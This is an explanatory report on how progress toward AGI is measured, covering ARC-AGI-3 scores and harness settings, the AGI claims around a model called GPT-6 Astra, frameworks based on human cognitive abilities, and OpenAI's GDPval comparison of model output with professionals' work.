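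Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on what the harness kept from earlier moves. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote down. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that this harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's adapter preserves the reasoning between moves and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

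More reasoning effort did not make up for Astra's forgetting under the standard harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, far above its best result under the standard harness at any setting.

The case for the standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike and keeps human help out of the score. ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, argued in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that models need less of a harness as they get smarter, and that an AGI would need none. Harnesses built for the test can mislead. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so much of the skill had come from the people who designed the harness. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99% on the public games with Claude models that scored very little without help, as described in *Frontier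 Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game.

OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, uses general-purpose settings that are available to any customer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet calls general-purpose settings fair if testers report them along with the cost, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. Kamradt had taken a similar view in the spring, counting whatever a company offers all its customers behind its API as part of the model.

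Every score on this test depends partly on the software that shows the model the grid and passes on its moves. TNW's objection that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model, would therefore apply to any score. Whether the software keeps or deletes the model's reasoning after each move is a design choice. The adapter, which keeps it, is better for comparing a model with people, since the human testers remembered what they had been thinking, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Many early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump over Sol for two months.

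ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs. No model had done so by early December 2026.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At a briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He cited the ARC-AGI-3 score and stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer.

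Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre OpenAI uses in Texas, and his post also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web (2026). Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The best models then scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so whatever Huang meant by AGI was not something this test measures.

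Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts that Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he expects that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the claim cannot be assessed because no definition of AGI is stable enough to test it. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

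The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, was more impressed than one might expect. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated that the model built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach Marcus had championed for years. It was still unknown how robust this ability was, and Marcus predicted many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. This objection was the easiest to check because other tests of Astra already existed.

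### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. Many of these tests had no result for Astra. The society used evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other tests involve robots or driving, which a language model cannot attempt on its own.

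The scores Astra did have varied widely. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a text-only command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are much lower than its near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A low percentage need not mean that Astra does worse than people, who might also score 41% on AutomationBench. But the results do show that a system can learn unfamiliar games with superhuman efficiency and still fail more than half the tasks on a test of practical work.

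The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

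### Whether the goalposts moved

Refusing to call a system AGI after it passes the ARC-AGI-3 test can look like bad faith. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Its example is Marcus, who helped develop one definition of AGI but now points to ten tasks from a bet, several of which seem to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. But the bet dates from 2024, so he did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. The fairer complaint is that he has two standards and can cite whichever one is still unmet.

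ARC Prize has a better defence, because its staff had said beforehand what a pass would mean. In the spring of 2026, when no model had reached 1%, the game developer Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". He added that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be confident that AGI had not arrived. Chollet had said in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Solving one set of tasks does not meet that criterion, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between AI and people a "moving target".

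Some of ARC Prize's publicity was less careful. ARC Prize opened its report on the human testers by stating that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", and presented the data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. A reader could reasonably infer that an AI with human-level results would be AGI. ARC Prize's people also misjudged how hard the test was. Donkers believed that only a completely new kind of system would saturate it, and that a big laboratory could not do so by spending more money and using more computing power. OpenAI saturated it within six months. This error is a reason to trust ARC Prize's forecasts less than its tests, but it does not make the refusal to call Astra AGI wrong.

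ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones, which the organisers call the "invention gap". Chollet's criterion for AGI, however, concerns tasks that are easy for regular people. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most people could not come up with either, a model's failure on it would not count against AGI under that criterion, and ARC Prize would find it much harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts.

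### What a pass shows

Before Astra, the best models could not play some simple games that members of the public could work out in minutes. People who doubted that AI was close to AGI could cite this as evidence, but they no longer can. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI reasoning was still tied to what a model already knew. Astra's success at unfamiliar games with hidden rules is evidence that this has become less true.

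ARC-AGI-3 also measures skills that the earlier versions missed. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule from examples without being good at exploring, guessing the goal and planning.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. In the games, unlike in most jobs, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, nothing happens while the player is thinking, and there is always a way to win. Walsh describes the test as a measure of fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence.

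A high score also does not require a general system. The research company Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, using a system it entered specifically to play these games. Few people would call that system AGI. The competition uses a different set of hidden games, so this score is not strictly comparable with Astra's 62.7% under the standard harness. Astra's result is more impressive because Astra is a general-purpose model.

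## Scoring an AI against the range of human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, which is only one of many human mental abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have classified these abilities and designed tests for each kind. AI researchers have drawn on that work to test systems across the whole range, so that a system cannot pass by excelling at only a few abilities.

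### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind introduced the idea of rating AI by percentiles of human performance in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which sets out five levels. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

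The framework rates generality separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and in September 2023 the leading chatbots reached it on only a few, such as writing short essays and simple code. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as emerging AGI. They thought that "competent AGI" came closest to what most people mean by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to the exceptional level.

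The levels cannot be used as a test yet, because Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They did not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything.

### The AGI score

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks organized according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory.

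The AGI score has ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. This table gives an example of a task from each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
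| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; state facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
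| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a text | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Most points depend on passing a threshold. The two points for common sense require more than 85% on one public benchmark and more than 80% on another, with no partial credit. To earn both science points, a model needs the top mark in at least two of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which pupils take at the end of secondary school. One point for reasoning requires fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

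To test induction, the ability to find a rule from examples, the team uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are grids of shapes with one piece missing. It keeps two private sets of these puzzles, each with one version in pictures and one described in words. On each version, a model gets no points if it scores below the human average, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th.

The framework is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than a single benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals. The team treats good performance on most of the datasets it names as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers.

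Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain tested, not for somebody with a college degree. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore does not mean that it is 57% as able as an educated adult. Full marks would require competition-level mathematics, results above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and the ability to produce images and short videos, and few educated adults could meet all three requirements. The researchers didn't give the whole battery to a sample of people, so there is no human total to compare with GPT-5's.

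### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but no higher in long-term storage, long-term retrieval or speed. It scored zero for storage because models stop learning when their training ends and start each session with no memory of the last. It also scored zero for accuracy in retrieval. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Khoja co-wrote the definition of AGI on which the score is based.

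Vision accounts for much of the rest. On IntPhys 2, a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, but the AGI score requires more than 90%.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close all of these gaps except long-term storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

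The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score for GPT-6 Astra or its competitors. Under the scale's weights, Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, the result behind the AGI claims of September 2026, could directly add at most three points to GPT-5's score. Hendrycks and colleagues link the ARC tests to induction and the card-sorting point, both part of on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 had only three points left to gain in that domain.

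### The averaging problem

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total, like any average, can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

Another remedy is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. If the memory score is 0 and the other nine are 100, the geometric mean is 0, while the arithmetic mean is 90. But the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. If the memory score rises from 0 to 1, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 63, although the system is hardly any more useful.

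Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one average by using a whole family of them. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent p is

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p = −1. The lower p is, the more the weakest domain pulls down the result. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1.

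GPT-5 scores 58% when p is 1, one point above its published total. Its score falls to 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0, and is close to zero for the negative values of p. Averaged over the full range of p, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. By the same formula, the system with perfect scores in nine domains and no memory would get about 38%.

Fourati argues that 24% is a more realistic score for GPT-5 than 58% because the model had similarly low scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't mean its abilities are 96% balanced.

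The coherence-based measure also depends on the value substituted for zeros. A score of exactly zero would make the formula break down at negative exponents, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. If the floor were 1% instead, GPT-5 would score about 36% rather than 24%. Fourati also calculates the effect of raising GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% with its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by three points from 58%, while the coherence-based measure more than doubles, to roughly 55%. Most of the gap between the two measures therefore comes from this one domain.

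That would be reasonable if a zero meant a complete lack of ability, but often it only means that a model missed a threshold. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, yet Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test on which people average 88.9%. Fourati calls 24% an upper bound because the domain scores are arithmetic means, and several would fall to nearly zero if calculated as geometric means. But the thresholds lower the scores, so 24% could just as well be too low.

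A simpler safeguard is to set a high enough pass mark. With ten equally weighted domains, a system can reach 90% while scoring zero in one, but 95% requires at least half marks in each. Khoja's forecast uses 95%, so the amnesiac system would not satisfy it.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 published benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. This does not show progress from GPT-5's 24%, because the two scores come from different tests and none of the 17 benchmarks tests continual learning. Fourati points out that such a percentage can measure progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

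### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has no total score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two that combine them. The basic ones are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two are problem solving and social cognition. General knowledge and mathematics have their own domains in the AGI score, but here they come under memory and problem solving. The framework doesn't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but the team wants testers to measure it throughout.

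Testing has three stages. The system first attempts several tasks for each faculty, which vary in format and in difficulty for people. No developer should have seen the tasks beforehand, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages, with their margins of error, make up the system's cognitive profile.

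The requirement for equal tools is hard to meet. If a system can look up historical events online, its answers show how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But people will use the system with its search tool, and its maker may not offer it without one. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that its measured intelligence will depend partly on the harness.

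In their paper, the team profiled hypothetical systems because the tests for real ones did not exist. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other abilities were public. They said they were working with academics to build held-out tests.

A later study by other researchers, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), estimates similar profiles for several AI systems, covering eight groups of abilities. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the order of strengths was much the same in every system. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence (the understanding, which human babies acquire, that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.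 Systems from different developers share this pattern, which suggests that their jaggedness comes from something in how all of them are built or trained. The estimates are on a statistical scale rather than in human percentiles, so they rank each system's abilities but don't show which ones exceed an average adult's.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that a mental test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on most other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this need not be true of AI.

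Raven's matrices also show that a test can measure different abilities in people and in AI models. In people, the test measures reasoning, since nearly everyone can see the shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored below most people when given the pictures. When given the same problems in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher, which put them ahead of most people. The picture version evidently measured the models' ability to interpret images more than their reasoning. In a similar case, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores dropped sharply.

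"A Definition of AGI" partly addresses this by using Raven's matrices only as a direct measure of finding abstract rules, not to predict other abilities. It gives the picture and word versions equal weight, and does the same for all ten domains, because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI. Burnell and colleagues instead use a variety of tests for each ability. If a system does well on several differently built tests of attention, a quirk of any one format is unlikely to explain the result.

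This answers the objection to individual tests but not the objection to the list. The CHC domains reflect how human scores group together, and an AI's abilities may group differently. Using ten domains worth ten points each is then a convention, as Hendrycks and colleagues more or less accept when they call their weights one of many possible configurations. The human list is still useful for a definition of AGI based on human abilities, because it shows what an AI would have to match. It is less useful for finding out how an AI's mind is organised or for discovering abilities that people lack.

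The two frameworks also differ over what counts as having an ability. For example, an AI assistant might write notes during each conversation and consult them a week later. Burnell and colleagues say that only how well a system keeps track of information over time matters, not how it implements memory, so good notes could earn a good score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and document search as "capability contortions", which disguise a missing ability and break down when a task takes weeks. Whether this matters depends partly on how well such assistants perform in practice. The objection loses most of its force if assistants with notes can do everything that a colleague with a normal memory can. If they keep failing at long tasks, then a score of zero for memory correctly signals a real limitation.

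### What above-median scores would show

No published profile yet shows a system above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. Few people could match such a result. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even if the correlation between every pair were 0.5, the share would be about one in eleven. A system with this profile would be a better all-rounder than most adults in the sample, and critics could no longer point to a whole faculty in which it lagged behind ordinary people.

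An AI could score well on a faculty overall and still have serious gaps within it. Memory, for example, covers knowledge of facts, recollection of particular events, practised skills and remembering to do something later. The simplest way to score memory is to combine the results of all the tasks, but strong results can then hide weak ones, just as they can when scores are averaged across faculties. A system that knows an enormous number of facts could score above the median for memory while remembering nothing from the day before.

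The result also would not show that the system could do a skilled job, because the baseline is a general sample of adults. Levels of AGI sets a higher bar by comparing an AI with people who have the relevant skill. A person with good general abilities could train as an accountant, and a system with above-median learning ability might do the same, but someone would have to test this.

The profile also leaves out what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding to do poorly in complicated dealings with people. But they add that researchers have yet to establish these links between faculties and practical work by experiment.

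## GDPval and parity with professionals on single tasks

A cognitive profile compares an AI with adults in general, but an employer wants to know whether its work is as good as that of the person who does it now. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to test this on single tasks. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to GDP. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced the benchmark in September and reported that the best model at the time matched or beat professionals in just under half of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity less than three months later.

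### Choosing the occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care and finance. From each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total pay among those where people do most of the work on a computer. Eight sectors supply five occupations each, and retail trade supplies four. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and private detectives.

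GDPval used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation, to identify occupations that are mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Registered nurses qualified, but GDPval tests only nursing tasks that produce a document, such as a care plan.

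People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220 that the paper's results come from, so the scores aren't weighted by pay. Concierges, whose total pay is $1.8 billion, count as much as general and operations managers, whose total pay is $477 billion. A model that matches professionals on 70% of the tasks therefore may not match them on 70% of the work by value.

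### From a brief to a grade

The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each wrote a brief based on their own work, attached any files it required and included a finished product, or deliverable. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided. The median task in the public set takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

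OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists urgent care schedules among the products that GDPval tasks require. Suppose a health services manager writes a brief for next month's schedule at an urgent care clinic and attaches a spreadsheet of staff availability and a page of rules about rest days. The manager then makes a schedule that follows them. The model gets the same brief and files and has to deliver its own schedule without asking questions. A second manager compares the two schedules without knowing which is the AI's. This manager checks them against the rules, considers how clear and usable they are, and decides which is better or whether they are equally good.

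In the original study, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per task. The main score is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / all comparisons

If the nine verdicts on the clinic schedule were four wins, two ties and three losses, the rate for that task would be 6/9, or 67%.

Graders spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, but their verdicts were noisy. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing between win and loss at random would give 50% agreement. Some graders may also have guessed which deliverable came from an AI. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

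### Reaching parity

GPT-4o, from spring 2024, had a win rate of 12.5% in the original study. The table shows the win-or-tie rates of later models and, where OpenAI published them, two stricter measures.

| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Clear wins | No ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | not given | not given |
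| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | not given | not given |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had set a record on GDPval, and the figure of 84.9% comes from the news digest *LLM Benchmark Watch*.

OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. Parity here means that graders rated the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's in at least half of the comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model can reach parity while losing more comparisons than it wins. Two equally good professionals who tied 21% of the time, as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, would each have a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was higher, at 70.9%. It won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%, so it would still reach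 parity if ties were excluded.

This human baseline sets a much higher bar than the median person would, since the median person could not draft a usable legal brief or engineering drawing. The bar is probably also higher than the median worker in each occupation would set, because OpenAI selected people with long experience and a record of promotion. But each task has only one human deliverable, so a model has to match one strong professional, not the best in the field.

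The benchmark tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on its own adaptation of the benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, which gives models Elo ratings based on direct comparisons of their work. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 against Sol's 45, so it may have done less checking and polishing. The ratings don't show how either model compares with professionals.

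### Savings after review and repair

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it reported that models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. Those figures cover only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save after checking the model's work and redoing it when it was not good enough. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt (R). If the model takes M minutes and its work is good enough with probability w, then

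expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, about 1/90 of the professional's time, and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and does the task themselves when it fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.18. If the professional keeps retrying until the model succeeds, the factors are 1.39 for speed and 1.63 for cost. With GPT-4o, trying the model first slows the professional down.

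Newer models fail less often, but the time people spend reviewing their work still limits the savings. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals. With that speed and a success rate of 70.9%, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5. Even a model that answered instantly and never failed would give a speed-up of only 404/109, or about 3.7, unless people spent less time checking its work.

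These estimates could be too low, because they count every losing deliverable as useless and leave out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work. They could also be too high, because they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They preferred the model's version in 23% of these cases. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, this implies a catastrophic error in roughly one deliverable in fifty.

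### How realistic the tasks are

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has fallen short as a leading indicator of automation, because models reached parity while AI's economic effects remained muted. It attributes this to a general weakness of benchmarks, which have to use clean, closed-ended tasks to be quick and automatic to run, whereas real work is messy. GDPval's main scores come from human graders, so the need for automatic grading doesn't explain its design. But comparing two deliverables fairly still requires a tidy task, because the brief has to contain everything that both sides need.

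In a real job, working out what to do is often part of the work. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval leaves out such conversations, along with feedback on drafts, proprietary software and knowledge that people pick up on the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the full prompts help by cutting them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment doesn't show how much shorter prompts would affect newer models.

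Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells training data, deliberately includes incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client who moved out of her home in August 2024 asks whether it would be better for tax to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax exemption on either date. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which a good adviser would have pointed out in case the sale was delayed.

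Grading by preference is another weakness, because it can reward appearance as well as substance. In the original study, GPT-5 was particularly good at accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 at formatting and layout, and Claude scored higher overall. Telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points, although the instruction added no subject knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. The PowerPoint and plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. Presentation is also part of professional work, since a client may reject a correct report that is hard to read.

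OpenAI's researchers acknowledge most of these limits and plan more interactive versions. The experts who graded the tasks judged 89% of the briefs to be about as clear and detailed as real ones. This is good evidence that professionals receive such briefs, but it doesn't show how much of their time they spend on work briefed this way.

Patwardhan and colleagues had replied in advance to the point about muted economic effects. They designed GDPval to measure what models can do before people adopt them widely, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Epoch AI also published its criticism only eight weeks after GPT-5.2 came out, which is far too soon to expect much change in economic statistics. But if effects can take decades, their absence can hardly ever count against the benchmark, so its defenders need some earlier sign that the scores matter.

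OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) looks for such a sign in how businesses use its models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their usage to the most advanced models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few departments, this correlation could easily be due to chance. The study also measures requests to OpenAI's models, which can increase without people getting more work done.

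### How well benchmarks cover occupations

Most tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, concern programming. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford used a language model to match more than 10,000 test items from 43 agent benchmarks to the work activities and skills in the O*NET database. The table compares the items with employment and pay in three groups of occupations.

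| Occupational group | Test items | US workers | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | $1,326 billion |

Per worker, computing has about 27 times as many test items as management. The average score on these benchmarks could therefore rise mainly because models are getting better at programming.

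GDPval had the best coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 47.8% of computer-based work activities and 58.5% of skills. All 43 together covered only 56.5% of the activities. Such percentages depend on how finely the list divides up work. By OpenAI's count, the public GDPval tasks cover 63% of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 14% of 1,470 specific tasks. A broad activity counts as covered if a single test item involves it, so even these figures overstate coverage.

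Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject broad coverage as a goal. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where advanced models pay off most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and they think it is a mistake to base a benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. Their rival benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026. The benchmark may be a sensible way to track where AI will earn money, but it is a worse proxy for AGI than GDPval in one respect, because a system could master all of its fields and still be unable to do most people's work.

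### From tasks to jobs

If a model matches professionals on single tasks, an employer can give it a well-defined piece of work and expect a result that is usually about as good as an experienced employee's. That could change how people in an occupation spend their day without replacing any of them. OpenAI describes most jobs as "more than just a collection of tasks", and expects people to spend more time on the creative parts that require judgement.

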